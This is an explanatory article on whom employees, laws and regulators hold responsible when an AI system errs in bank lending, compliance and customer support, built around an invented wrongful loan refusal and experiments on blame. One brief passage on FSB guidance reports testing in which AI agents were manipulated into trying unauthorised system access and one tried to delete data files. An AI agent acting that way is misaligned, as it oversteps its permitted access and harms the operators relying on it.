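# Perceived accountability for AI-assisted decisions: whom employees hold responsible when an AI system errs, and whether human review reassures them

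## What does it mean to be accountable for an AI-assisted decision?

Perceived accountability is a person's belief about who must answer for a decision, regardless of the rules. It is a topic in organisational psychology, with roots in moral philosophy and the study of public administration. It matters for AI because banks, compliance departments and support centres now use AI systems in work that an employee still signs or delivers. When the result is wrong, the employee's view of who should answer for it may differ from the employer's, the regulator's or the customer's.

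### A refused loan

In an invented case, a woman on parental leave applies to her bank for a loan. An AI system that the bank licenses from a vendor scores the application and marks it amber, which means a person has to review it. A risk analyst opens the file, sees the low score and the reasons listed under it, checks the payslips and signs a refusal. Four months later the customer complains, and the bank finds that it should have lent her the money. The model had treated her lower income on parental benefit as permanent. A letter from her employer on page nine of the file gave the date of her return to work.

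The analyst provides human review, also called a "human in the loop", in which a person checks an AI output and can approve, change or reject it before it takes effect. HIIG's *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), an interview-based study from a Berlin research institute, describes a broadly similar process in real lending. Credit bureaus supply scores, the bank applies a traffic-light model, and analysts decide the amber cases. Most of the systems in the study still run on fixed if-then rules, so the invented bank's system is somewhat more advanced than most.

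Six parties might have to answer for the refusal.

| Who | What they knew | What they controlled |
|---|---|---|
| The risk analyst | The score, the listed reasons and as much of the file as she read; not how the model treats benefit payments | Whether to approve, refuse or ask for more documents, with a target of forty files a day |
| Her manager | How fast the team works and how often it departs from the score; nothing about this file | The target |
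| The bank's model team | The test results, and that few test cases involved parental leave | The cut-offs between green, amber and red |
| The vendor | How it had trained the model; little about this bank's customers | The model and the reasons it displays |
| The bank | That any scoring system turns away some good customers | Whether to use the system, and how many analysts to employ |
| The AI system | Nothing, in the sense of grasping what a refusal is | It produced the score, with no power to weigh whether it should |

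### Responsibility, accountability, liability and blame

A person or organization is morally responsible for an outcome when others can fairly praise or blame them for it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press handbook, separates this from two other senses of the word. Causal responsibility means only having played a part in the events that led to the outcome. The credit bureau that supplied correct data about the applicant was responsible in this sense, but nobody would blame it. Role responsibility is the duty that comes with a post, such as the analyst's duty to read amber files properly. Someone who neglects such a duty may deserve blame.

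Accountability, as Bovens (2007) defines it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, means that an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens developed the idea for European public bodies, but it fits a bank well enough. If the bank's complaints unit can ask the analyst why she refused the loan and put a note on her record, she is accountable to it. The consequences may be informal and need not follow in every case, but they must be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. By that standard, a vendor that publishes a description of its model is transparent, but it becomes accountable only when someone can question it about the description and act on the answers.

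*Computer Says No* (Adensamer, Gsenger and Klausner, 2021) adopts definitions from an earlier literature review, in which responsibility (in the role sense) is the obligation to perform a task satisfactorily, and accountability is answering for whether somebody did. Inside an organisation, a manager can delegate responsibility but usually not accountability, so a manager who gives the amber files to the analyst still has to answer for how the team reads them.

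Liability is legal exposure to damages, fines or other penalties. In the loan case it would probably fall first on the bank, depending on lenders' legal duties. To blame somebody is to resent, reproach or punish them for what happened, and people can blame the wrong person. The customer may blame the clerk who gave her the news. The bank may blame the analyst because her name is on the form. That could put the analyst in what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they hardly controlled. The analyst could be accountable, the bank liable, the clerk blamed and the model team more responsible than any of them.

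### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually set two conditions for moral responsibility: control over the outcome and knowledge of it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) requires that a person know the particular facts surrounding the action and be able to choose freely among suitable alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it behaves, and an operator who uses it accordingly takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns to the manufacturer. For example, someone who burns down a house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

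Matthias argues that this arrangement does not work for learning systems. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read as rules, so the designer can only test it and observe its behaviour. Some systems also keep learning in use, so their behaviour changes after testing in response to people and situations the designer never encountered. Because they learn by trial and error, they cannot work without making some errors. One of his examples is an adaptive lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making him miss a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this because the lift had adjusted its own settings to the traffic in the building. Nobody met both conditions, so it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible. Matthias calls this the responsibility gap.

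He considered the obvious remedy, having a human expert verify each output and take responsibility for it, but dismissed it in a footnote. He gave the example of a cancer-detection system for regions without experienced pathologists, and reasoned that if an expert were available for every case, nobody would need the machine. Lenders, however, use a scoring system and an analyst together, at least for unclear files. The analyst's accountability then depends largely on whether her check gives her real control and knowledge or only adds her signature.

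*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) applies the two conditions to people who oversee AI systems. To be responsible, an overseer must understand why the system is going wrong and how to prevent the harm, and must have caused or contributed to the outcome. A "pseudo-choice", where the only alternative to the recommended action could not help, does not qualify. Adensamer and colleagues add that the overseer needs the skill to question the system critically. The loan analyst partly meets these conditions. She could have turned to page nine and had the power to approve, but she did not know how the model treated parental benefit, and forty files a day left little time to find out. It seems fair to hold her partly responsible, but it would be hard to argue that most of the responsibility is hers.

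The main reply to Matthias is that he requires too much control for responsibility. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and badly injures a cyclist. The driver had no control at that moment, but he knew that a seizure was possible, could weigh the risk and chose to drive. According to the chapter, that is enough to make him responsible. The same applies to those who design or deploy an AI system. They only need to be able to foresee the kind of error, not the particular one, and ignorance is no excuse where their role obliges them to know. The bank could not have known that this applicant would be wrongly refused, but it could have known that applicants with unusual incomes were at risk, and its model team had the thin test data.

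In lending, this reply looks stronger than the original argument because wrongful refusal is such a foreseeable error. But the chapter concedes that a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the harm. Its examples also point to the user as the most obvious person to hold responsible, such as the commander who deploys an autonomous weapon or the occupant of a self-driving car. In a bank, the "user" could mean either the analyst or the bank. The analyst works with the system every day, but Adensamer and colleagues observe that employees in her position mostly have no say in whether or how the employer introduces it. The reply depends on someone having knowingly chosen to run the risk, and here that was the bank.

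The older "problem of many hands" remains. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987 and nearly 200 people died, those responsible included a crew member who left the doors open and designers who fitted no warning lights. It was hard to work out how much responsibility each person bore. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical banking case in which the loan officer insists that she followed the workflow, the vendor replies that the model only made a recommendation, and compliance cannot find a single decisive act. HIIG found that no person or institution in the lending process had a complete overview of it, which makes such disputes more likely and harder to settle.

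In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that both sides of the debate define the problem too narrowly. Matthias's gap concerns culpability, or whether anyone deserves blame. They add gaps in moral accountability (people cannot explain their own decisions to each other), public accountability (officials cannot explain theirs to citizens) and active responsibility (people do not see, or do not act on, their duty to prevent harm). These three gaps can arise without a learning system, for example in a complicated bureaucracy. If an analyst cannot tell the customer why her score was low, one of them remains even if the bank accepts all the blame for the refused loan. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also doubt that an appeal to reasonable care settles the matter, since the dispute is about what counts as reasonable care with AI.

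*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that present AI systems cannot be held responsible, because praise and punishment make sense only for someone they can affect. The vendor can retrain the model, which may well prevent the next wrong refusal, but this repairs the model rather than punishing it. The chapter leaves open whether future machines might differ.

### Expecting to be judged

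The analyst may see her accountability differently, and organisational psychologists study such beliefs as felt accountability. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) defines this as a person's expectation that an audience that matters to them will evaluate what they do, and that rewards or sanctions will depend on the evaluation. A person can feel accountable even if no evaluation takes place. The audience is usually a boss, a colleague or a customer, though some researchers also count the person's own conscience. Perceived accountability for AI-assisted work is slightly wider, because it includes the analyst's beliefs about whether her manager or the vendor will have to answer for the decision.

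Most researchers follow the psychologist Philip Tetlock in treating felt accountability as a state of mind, because people act on their own understanding of the rules. People tend to think harder before they decide if they expect to answer to an audience whose preferences they do not know. If they know what the audience wants, they often choose the option that is easiest to defend. If they learn only afterwards that they must answer for a decision, they tend to justify what they have already done. For example, if an analyst believes that her manager questions her only when she departs from the AI system's score, agreeing with the score is the safe choice for her.

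Researchers measure these beliefs in three main ways, most commonly with agreement scales. The most widely used scale, by Hochwarter and colleagues (2007), has eight statements, such as "I often have to explain why I do certain things at work". Hall and colleagues point out that only one of the eight refers directly to having to explain oneself, and that two concern top management, whom most employees of a large firm never meet. They conclude that the scale mainly measures felt responsibility. They also note that most people say yes when asked whether they feel accountable, possibly because that answer sounds good. Because the scale covers work in general, it cannot show whether the analyst feels more exposed on amber files than on others.

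Scales written for AI experiments are more relevant. After participants oversaw a delivery drone in a simulation, Faas and colleagues asked them to rate, on a seven-point scale, how responsible they themselves, the system and its developer were for a crash. Separate items covered causing the crash, foreseeing it, blame and punishment. Participants rated each party separately, so they could hold all three fully responsible, or none. Faas and colleagues acknowledge that they did not ask about the company that deployed the drone or the overseer's employer.

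Nyilasy and colleagues told participants that an audit had found a bank's lending team at fault, and asked them to place a marker on a slider from 0 to 100, with the human teammate at one end and the AI system at the other. Assigning more responsibility to the human therefore meant assigning less to the AI system. (The slider in their first study ran from "I am not responsible" to "I am responsible", which is less clearly a division.) This is a sensitive way to compare two parties, but respondents can't use it to hold the manager, the vendor or the bank responsible. Most of the studies also averaged the answers to three questions: on whom the outcome depended, who was most responsible and who should take most of the punishment. Respondents tended to answer them alike, but the average still combines causation, responsibility and blame, which could apply to different people in a case like the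 refused loan.

Interviews can cover everyone whom a slider leaves out, as well as employees' reasons for holding someone responsible. HIIG's interviews revealed, for instance, that some bank staff did not know whether the system they were using relied on AI or fixed rules. This bears directly on the knowledge condition, and a slider would have missed it. However, interviews cannot easily establish how common a belief is or what causes it. Employees may also give a researcher the same answer about responsibility that they would give their manager.

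### Reviewing, passing on and relying

All these methods can mislead if researchers treat "working with AI" as one situation. Employees encounter AI-assisted decisions from at least three positions, and what would reassure them depends on their position.

The bank analyst who reviews an AI output has decision authority, meaning the power to settle the outcome and override the system, even if her workload limits how often she can use it. Human review in itself hardly reassures her, because it is why her name is on the form. She might feel safer with more time per file, a clearer account of what drives the score, or confidence that the bank will treat an honest mistake as one.

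In the banks that HIIG describes, front-desk staff can see the scores but have no authority where the light is clearly green or red, and a red file can be refused before any person has examined it. The staff still have to face the customer and pass on the decision. It helps them to know that someone with authority has looked at the case, or will look if asked. One adviser told HIIG about parents on parental leave. He would never have expected to be able to offer them a mortgage, until a caseworker told him to process the application manually. A support agent who relays an AI system's answer about a blocked card is in a very similar position, and may have nobody to call.

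A third employee relies on work that a colleague has reviewed. Suppose an account manager turns down the same customer's overdraft a month after the loan was refused, because the file contains a refusal signed by an analyst. She never sees the AI score and may not know there was one. She is reassured because she trusts the analyst, but her trust is justified only if the analyst had the time and information to check the case properly, and she cannot tell that from the signature.

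## Whom do laws, regulators and employers hold responsible?

If refusing the loan broke a rule, the bank would almost certainly be held responsible. In the UK, regulators could also pursue a named senior manager. The analyst who signed the refusal answers mainly to her employer, and a regulator could act against her only if she was personally at fault. The law is hardest on individuals in anti-money-laundering work, where a junior employee can commit a crime by failing to report a suspicion.

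| Rule or ruling | The firm | A named senior person | The front-line employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Senior Managers and Certification Regime | Yes | Yes, for not taking reasonable steps | Only for personal misconduct |
| US model risk guidance | Yes, through bank supervision | No single person; the board and senior management oversee | No |
| US duty to give reasons for refusing credit | Yes | No | No |
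| UK money-laundering law | Yes | Yes, the reporting officer | Yes, for not reporting a suspicion |
| *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Yes | No | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes; the vendor has separate duties | No | No |
| GDPR Article 22 | Yes; sometimes the credit bureau too | No | No |

### Senior managers and staff in UK banks

The UK introduced the Senior Managers and Certification Regime for banks in 2016. After the financial crisis, regulators had struggled to discipline individual executives for failures that ran through many departments, an example of the problem of many hands. Each senior manager now needs a regulator's approval and has a written statement of responsibilities. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can penalise a senior manager if it proves that the firm broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager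 did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach.

One wrong refusal would seldom get that far, but if the model had misread parental benefit in hundreds of files, the regulator might treat this as a failure to look after customers properly. It could then ask the executive in charge of retail lending whether anyone had checked how the model handled unusual incomes, and what the executive did in response.

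The regime has no separate post for AI, so responsibility falls to the business area or the technology department. In Supervisory Statement 1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority (the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks) expects larger banks to give one senior manager overall responsibility for their model risk framework. Several firms called the statement pragmatic at roundtables summarised by the Bank of England (2026).

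It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps when the system is hard to understand. In an earlier speech, the Bank's Deputy Governor, Sarah Breeden, said that only a third of firms surveyed by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) claimed to understand completely the AI they used. The law firm Slaughter and May saw a hint in the speech that practical guidance might follow. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to explain by the end of the year what it expects of senior managers when AI causes harm. The committee also accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach, a description Breeden (2026) rejected in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

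A bank must certify each year that employees below senior manager level are fit for their jobs if those jobs could cause significant harm. Conduct rules cover almost everyone else apart from support staff such as receptionists. They require an analyst to work with due skill, care and diligence, but she breaches them only if she is personally culpable. That means she acted deliberately or fell below a reasonable standard in the circumstances, which would include a workload of forty files a day. She would have a fairly good defence if she read most of each file and missed a letter on page nine, but little defence if she never opened the files.

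### Model risk and reasons for refusal in the United States

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued SR 11-7, guidance that asked US banks to subject their models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need competence, incentives and enough influence for others to act on what they find. In April 2026 the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced SR 11-7 with revised guidance that does not cover generative AI or agentic AI, which carries out a series of actions on its own. The revised guidance still covers a conventional loan-scoring model, but not a language model that drafts the refusal letter. Both versions address the bank, and neither makes an individual reviewer legally answerable for a model's error.

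The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, separately require a lender to notify an applicant of its decision, normally within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not simply reply that she failed to meet the required score or its internal standards.

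Under the official commentary to Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives for refusing credit must match how it made the decision. If the decision was based on a score, the reasons must be factors the system actually scored, and if a person used judgement, they must be factors that person actually reviewed. An analyst who refuses a loan because of something in the payslips but copies the model's listed reasons into the letter therefore produces an inaccurate notice, for which the lender is responsible. The rule has no exception for models that are too complicated to explain, so a bank cannot excuse itself by saying that its vendor keeps the method secret.

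### Sign-offs and the three lines of defence

Many banks divide risk control into three lines of defence. The Financial Stability Board's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft from the body that coordinates financial regulators internationally, applies this model to AI. The business unit that uses a system is the first line and assesses its risks and results. Risk and compliance departments are the second line, which keeps an overview of the whole firm and makes independent assessments. Internal audit, the third line, checks that the arrangement works. In the loan case, the analyst and her manager belong to the first line, and whoever independently validated the scoring model belongs to the second. A weak validation may have affected far more customers than the analyst's error, but it is harder to trace because her name is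 on the form and the validation is not recorded in individual files.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) recommends that firms document who is responsible at each stage of a system's life. It also suggests that firms assign different staff to build a system and to monitor it after launch. Some large banks already keep a central inventory that lists each system's purpose, risk rating, approvals and responsible staff, while some banks that use less AI keep spreadsheets. Such an inventory would at least partly fix the problem HIIG found in German lending, where nobody had a complete overview of the process.

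Two-person sign-off, often called the four-eyes principle, is older than AI. For loans that a bank classes as risk-relevant, the German regulator BaFin requires two approving votes, one from the sales side and one from a separate back-office department. For other loans, the bank may decide that one vote is enough. The Financial Stability Board suggests a similar control for AI agents, with human approval or dual authorisation for payments above a set value.

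A second signature is useful only if the second person checks more than the first signature. Two people who see the same score and listed reasons are likely to make the same mistake, and each may assume that the other has read the file. Signing does not transfer the bank's liability to the people who sign, but mainly gives the employer a record of whom to question.

### The money-laundering reporting officer

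Compliance staff carry more personal legal risk. UK banks must appoint a nominated officer to receive employees' reports of suspected money laundering. This is usually the money-laundering reporting officer, a senior manager who needs FCA approval. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, a bank employee commits an offence if they know or suspect that someone is laundering money, or have reasonable grounds to, and fail to report it promptly. The employee meets this duty by telling the nominated officer, who must then decide whether to report it to the National Crime Agency. Either could face up to five years in prison for failing to report. An employee who had no suspicion has a defence if the employer never provided the required training, but the officer has no such defence.

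These duties predate the use of AI systems to sort alerts, and they fit it somewhat awkwardly. Suppose a system rates a suspicious transfer as low risk and closes the alert before anyone sees it. No employee has formed a suspicion, and the officer's criminal duty probably does not apply either, because it depends on information from an internal report. But FCA rules make the officer responsible for overseeing the firm's controls against money laundering, including the threshold at which the system closes alerts. A compliance analyst who closes the alert on the system's advice is more exposed, because a prosecutor could argue that the file in front of her gave reasonable grounds for suspicion.

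The FCA pursues individual officers. In 2016 it fined Sonali Bank (UK) about £3.25 million for poor controls. It also fined the bank's reporting officer, Steven Smith, £17,900 and barred him from holding such a post again. It criticised him partly for not impressing on senior management how badly his department needed more resources. FCA rules require the firm to give the officer enough authority and resources, but the FCA evidently expects an officer who lacks them to say so, in writing if possible.

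### The airline and its chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known ruling on AI in customer support. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page with the opposite rule, that the airline gave no bereavement refunds after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied within the 90 days, but the airline refused.

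Air Canada argued before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate and awarded C$650.88 in damages, or about C$812 with interest and fees.

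The ruling comes from a small-claims tribunal and does not bind other courts, but it applies ordinary law on careless statements, and the same reasoning would probably apply to a bank. No employee had to answer for the chatbot's mistake. One of the airline's representatives had admitted to Moffatt that the chatbot's words were misleading and had noted the problem for the company to correct, but Moffatt still did not get the refund. That representative was in much the same position as a front-desk adviser with a red file. If the representative had instead repeated the chatbot's answer, the airline would normally still have been liable to the customer, because employers are liable for what their staff tell customers at work. Any discipline would have been a matter between the airline and the representative.

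### Overseers under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud. A bank could therefore have strict duties for its loan model and much lighter ones for the fraud system that blocks a customer's card. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out systems that only follow rules written by people, so many of the lending systems described in HIIG's interviews are probably exempt.

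Article 14 requires the provider (here the vendor) to design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

Article 26 applies to the deployer, which is the bank. It must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also tell workers before it uses a high-risk system in their workplace, and tell applicants that such a system is involved in decisions about them. If the vendor never explained how the model treats parental benefit, the analyst's ignorance would point to a failure under Article 14. If the vendor did explain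 but the bank gave her no training or no time to use it, the bank may have breached Article 26. A deployer that breaches Article 26 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, but the Act sets no penalty for the analyst.

These duties do not yet apply to lenders. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the EU's member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for credit scoring and similar uses.

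### When the score counts as the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies, whether a system uses AI or fixed rules. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must still let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. European data protection authorities have long held that token human review does not take a decision outside Article 22, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the outcome.

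This left a gap between lenders and credit bureaus, which the Court of Justice of the European Union addressed in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. A lender had refused a woman in Germany a loan after the credit bureau SCHUFA supplied a poor score. She asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of the method, but it withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that the lender had made the decision. The lender could not have explained the score either, because it had never seen the calculation.

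The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused applicants whose scores were too low. A credit bureau whose scores are used this way must therefore comply with Article 22 itself, although the lender keeps its own duties. In February 2025, in a case about a €10-a-month phone contract, the Court added that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision.

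Under SCHUFA, a person's signature on a decision may not be enough to count as human review. If the analysts in the invented bank refuse nearly every amber file with a low score, a court could find that the score, not the analysts, decided those cases. National courts must determine from the facts how strongly a lender has to rely on a score before this happens.

The new Consumer Credit Directive avoids part of this difficulty. It requires national laws, which had to apply from 20 November 2026, to give consumers a right to human intervention whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person was also involved. Consumers can ask for a clear explanation, state their view and request a review of the decision. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, by contrast, permits more automated decisions than Article 22 does, provided that customers can still contest them and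 obtain human intervention.

### Regulators' doubts about human review

While EU law was extending the right to a human reviewer, several financial regulators were becoming less sure that they could rely so heavily on human review. Firms had raised the problem first. The Bank of England reported that participants at the roundtables in late 2025 said agentic AI challenged the whole idea of a human in the loop. Several wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what systems can do. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), from a meeting of industry and academic experts that February, record similar doubts. One member thought that errors might become so hard to detect that firms would have to monitor a system's components in real time, instead of only its outputs.

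In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that executives at the Bank and the FSB shared the concern and considered checking individual outputs an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI. They thought a firm should make someone responsible for the integrity of the entire process, as it would have before generative AI.

Breeden (2026) went further in *Agents of change*, a speech at the European Central Bank's forum in Sintra on 30 June. Breeden argued that existing rules did not anticipate autonomous agents, that firms probably could not count on a person to check everything an agent does, and that regulators might need more sophisticated ways of assigning accountability. Seers (2026), reporting for Reuters, described the speech as a potential shift after years in which the Bank of England had insisted that existing frameworks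 were enough. The speech concerned agents that trade in financial markets or shop and pay on a customer's behalf, where a person could hardly approve every step. Breeden left open who should be liable when such an agent makes an erroneous payment.

As firms use more AI agents, it becomes impractical for people to watch the agents' decisions in real time, according to the Financial Stability Board's June draft. The draft therefore describes several forms of oversight. A person may approve every decision, which suits cases where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. A person may step in only when something looks wrong, as when a chatbot passes a frustrated customer to a human agent. Or people may set the limits within which a system acts and keep the means to shut it down. The draft also counts customers' right to appeal, for example against a loan refusal, as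 oversight.

Whatever form oversight takes, the Financial Stability Board regards it as meaningful only if people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It recommends that firms reward reviewers for the quality of their decisions and investigate those who approve everything. Even where machines do most of the monitoring, it says, "financial institutions and individuals retain ultimate accountability". The draft does not specify which individuals. In a UK bank the obvious candidate is a senior manager, but an employer could also read the sentence as a reason to blame the reviewer.

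The FSB published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that it contains 12 voluntary practices, and that the revisions since June add material on agentic AI, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. In one of its case studies, a life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate AI agents into trying to access systems without permission. One agent tried to delete data files. Human oversight, in proportion to a system's risk, complexity and autonomy, is still one of the 12 practices, and clear responsibilities are another.

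### The case for mandatory review

Other officials want more human checks. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs' AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), watchdog official Merkeviciute argues that when a bank uses AI for credit assessments, people should check the results at numerous points, not just at the end of a long chain of automated steps. By the time a file reaches the last reviewer, an early mistake may look like an established fact. In the loan case, someone who checked how the system classified the applicant's income would have had a better chance of catching the error than an analyst who saw only a low score and a list of reasons.

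Another argument is fairness to the customer. A senior manager who answers for the whole process can fix a model that fails a hundred people, but cannot listen to each of them. The applicant on parental leave needs somebody who can read her employer's letter and change the outcome. The manager's accountability gives the bank a reason to employ such a person, but does not by itself entitle the applicant to one, which is why European law gives her that right directly.

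A third reason is that many banks may not be ready to rely on system-wide controls. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports an October survey of 300 banking executives in 31 countries. Of these, 99 per cent used AI in decision-making, but only 18 per cent had AI governance in operation. Forty-two per cent of the banks had no means of shutting down a malfunctioning model, and only 19 per cent monitored in real time whether a model's accuracy was declining. The software company SAS and Microsoft commissioned the survey, and both sell products to banks worried about these problems, so the exact figures deserve some caution. If the figures are roughly right, a bank that removed its reviewers today would often have little to put in their place.

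However, mandatory review may simply put the analyst in a moral crumple zone, where she takes the blame for a system she has little control over. A law can require a reviewer to have authority and training, but a regulator would find it much harder to tell whether she used them on a particular file. Much depends on how often reviewers catch errors in practice.

For loans, the case for mandatory review seems stronger than the case against it. A lender can delay a refusal by an hour while someone reads the file, and a customer can lose a home because of a mistake. Breeden's doubts apply more strongly to an agent that makes thousands of small payments a day. Drafted answers in customer support fall in between, because an employee can check each one, but only if the employer accepts longer waits for customers.

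## Whom do people blame when a human and an AI err together?

An analyst seldom faces legal action over one wrong refusal, but she, her manager, her colleagues and the customer still form views about who is to blame. Experiments on such judgements appear to give conflicting results. Participants who learn only that a team made a mistake hold a person more responsible if the teammate was an AI system than if it was another person. But when participants can see that the AI itself chose to do something harmful, they mostly blame the AI more.

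### Two reasons to expect people to blame the machine

Nyilasy and colleagues start from two well-known tendencies that would both lead people to blame the AI. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust algorithms, especially after seeing one make a mistake. The other is the self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame failures on other people or things. An AI system is convenient to blame, partly because it won't dispute the manager's account.

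*Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) found that people held an AI morally responsible for their own transgressions but not for other people's. An analyst who thinks this way would blame the AI's score for her own mistake, but say that a colleague who made the same mistake should have read the file.

### Four experiments on a bank's lending team

To test these predictions, Nyilasy and colleagues ran four online experiments with a total of 1,801 participants. Participants read about a bank employee who worked with either an AI system or a human colleague. The team checked loan applications against identity documents and payslips, then decided whether to accept or change the proposed amount. An audit later found the team responsible for a mistake, but nothing in the text suggested which teammate had caused it. Participants then divided 100 points of responsibility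 between the two teammates on the slider described earlier.

In the first experiment, 302 people imagined being the employee on a team that had set borrowing limits according to customers' backgrounds. Those with a human colleague gave themselves an average of 40.81 points out of 100, and those with an AI system gave themselves 47.81.

In the second experiment, 602 people judged a stranger, "Employee 1". Half read that the team had falsified clients' financial information, so that clients got loans they could not afford. The others read about a filing error that made another team work overtime. In the third experiment, 296 people imagined that they and their teammate had misjudged clients' finances and lent them too much. The fourth was again about discriminatory lending, and its 601 participants judged either themselves or somebody called Jo.

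The table gives the average points assigned to the human. The effect size, *d*, is each difference measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Mistake | Person judged | With an AI | With a human | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending (first experiment) | Oneself | 47.81 | 40.81 | 0.24 |
| Falsified finances | Employee 1 | 65.59 | 51.42 | 0.71 |
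| Filing error | Employee 1 | 64.96 | 53.83 | 0.60 |
| Unaffordable loans | Oneself | 58.85 | 48.49 | 0.52 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | Jo | 64.10 | 55.08 | 0.40 |
| Discriminatory lending (fourth experiment) | Oneself | 55.64 | 45.30 | 0.46 |

(For the falsified finances, the paper's summary gives 65.59 but its results section gives 64.59, which fits its other statistics better. The difference hardly matters.)

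In all six comparisons, participants assigned the human more of the responsibility when the teammate was an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues call this AI-induced human responsibility. The seriousness of the harm made no significant difference. Participants rated themselves eight to ten points less responsible than Jo, but an AI teammate raised both scores by about the same amount.

Nyilasy and colleagues conclude that the effect is strong enough to counteract the self-serving bias. That seems slightly too strong for the first experiment. People with an AI teammate took more responsibility than people with a human teammate did, but on average they still held the AI a little more responsible than themselves. In the third and fourth experiments, people with an AI teammate did take more than half of the responsibility.

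The questions may explain part of the difference, since only the later experiments asked who should take most of the punishment. Punishing an AI system is hard to imagine, so that question probably pushed some participants towards the human. The same story about discriminatory lending scored 47.81 in the first experiment, which asked one question, and 55.64 in the fourth, which averaged the answers to three.

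Participants also disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. When both teammates were human, most observers of Employee 1 stayed near the middle of the slider, because they had no reason to prefer either. In the falsification case, answers were about twice as spread out when one teammate was an AI. In the first experiment, they were more spread out than if participants had placed the marker at random, so some must have taken nearly all the responsibility while others gave nearly all of it to the AI. A bank that pairs analysts with a scoring system should therefore expect some analysts to blame themselves for the system's errors and others to blame the system.

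### Autonomy, self-worth and mind

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by perceived autonomy. People see an AI system as working within limits set by humans, so the human teammate looks like the one who could have questioned the decision or made a different one. In the second experiment, participants also used sliders to rate which teammate had more freedom, independence and say in the work. Employee 1 scored about 70 out of 100 with an AI teammate and about 53 with a human one.

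A mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect runs through an intermediate variable. Here, perceived autonomy accounted for about 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which an AI teammate raised the human's responsibility, leaving more than half of the effect unexplained.

The third experiment tested whether people take responsibility because AI threatens their self-worth. Someone who fears being replaced might admit mistakes to show that they still matter. But participants did not feel significantly more devalued by an AI teammate than by a human one, and those who felt more devalued took less responsibility, the opposite of what this explanation predicts.

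The fourth experiment measured perceived mind, meaning how far participants thought the teammate could tell right from wrong, understand feelings, remember things and make plans. They rated the AI about 3.6 on a seven-point scale and the human teammate between 4.6 and 5.0. However, these ratings did not significantly predict how participants divided responsibility.

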